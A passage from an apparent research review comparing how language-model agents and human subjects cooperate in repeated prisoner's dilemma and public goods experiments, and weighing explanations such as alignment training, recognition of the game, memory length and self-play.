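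With a fixed partner, the probability of another round had little effect on cooperation. The scores imply cooperation rates of 86, 77 and 84 percent at continuation probabilities of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. The risk-dominance threshold for these payoffs is 0.67. Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder found that people's cooperation rose with experience only when the continuation probability was well above this threshold, so people would probably cooperate more at 0.9 than at 0.7. But all three probabilities favour cooperation, so a probability below 0.5, where cooperation is not an equilibrium, would be a stronger test of whether the models respond to the continuation probability.

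The models cooperated less in groups than in pairs, as did people in Madrid. Judging by their scores, the models contributed about a third of the time in a repeated public goods game with three players. GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen3 often did not contribute even in the first round. The public goods game also has different payoffs, so group size may not be the only reason for the difference. A model that starts by defecting cannot reproduce the early decline in human cooperation, however well it responds to its partners later.

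### Possible causes of high, flat cooperation

Companies train chat models to be helpful and agreeable, which could make them cooperate too readily. None of these experiments with pairs tested this by comparing a model before and after that training. Zheng and colleagues attribute the differences between model families to training and alignment choices, but the families differ in many other ways. In the Zaragoza replica, Llama models with weakened alignment training had different cooperation curves from the originals, which is some evidence that this training matters. But the training cannot be enough on its own to make models cooperate, because five of the six chat models in *CoopEval* defected almost every time in one-off games. The exception, the older GPT-4o, cooperated about half the time in three of the four games. *CoopEval* speculates that even models without a reasoning mode may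 have learned to defect by training on other models' written reasoning.

A model might also recognise the prisoner's dilemma and repeat what it has read about it. Gao and Raffo's models still cooperated more than people when the choices were only colours, so the name of the game is not necessary for high cooperation. They did not run a version with the real name, so their results can't show whether hiding it made a difference. Ye and colleagues come closer to this comparison, with a standard wording that names the game and two alternatives that don't. Dropping the name changed cooperation by less than ten points in three of the four models. However, both alternatives still described one choice as cooperation and used the game's best-known payoffs, so a model could easily have recognised it.

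Limited memory is a less convincing explanation when agents play in pairs. Gao and Raffo's fixed-partner agents could see every earlier round, and three of the five still cooperated at a high, nearly constant rate. In *CoopEval*, agents with a fixed partner cooperated 85, 77 and 85 percent of the time when shown two, three and four earlier rounds. Ye and colleagues changed the format of the history but not its length, so the small effects they found don't show whether its length matters. A short memory could still matter more on a grid, where an agent must keep track of several neighbours.

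Pairing a model with a copy of itself could also keep the cooperation curve flat. If both copies cooperate in the first round, each then faces a cooperative partner and has little reason to change, and the history favours cooperation more with every round this continues. Human pairs can settle into the same pattern, but in Brussels many of them first spent up to 25 rounds trying different choices. Gao and Raffo's design cannot separate this mutual reinforcement from a general tendency to cooperate. One test would be to force one copy of Qwen to defect a few times early in the game and observe whether the pair returns to full cooperation.
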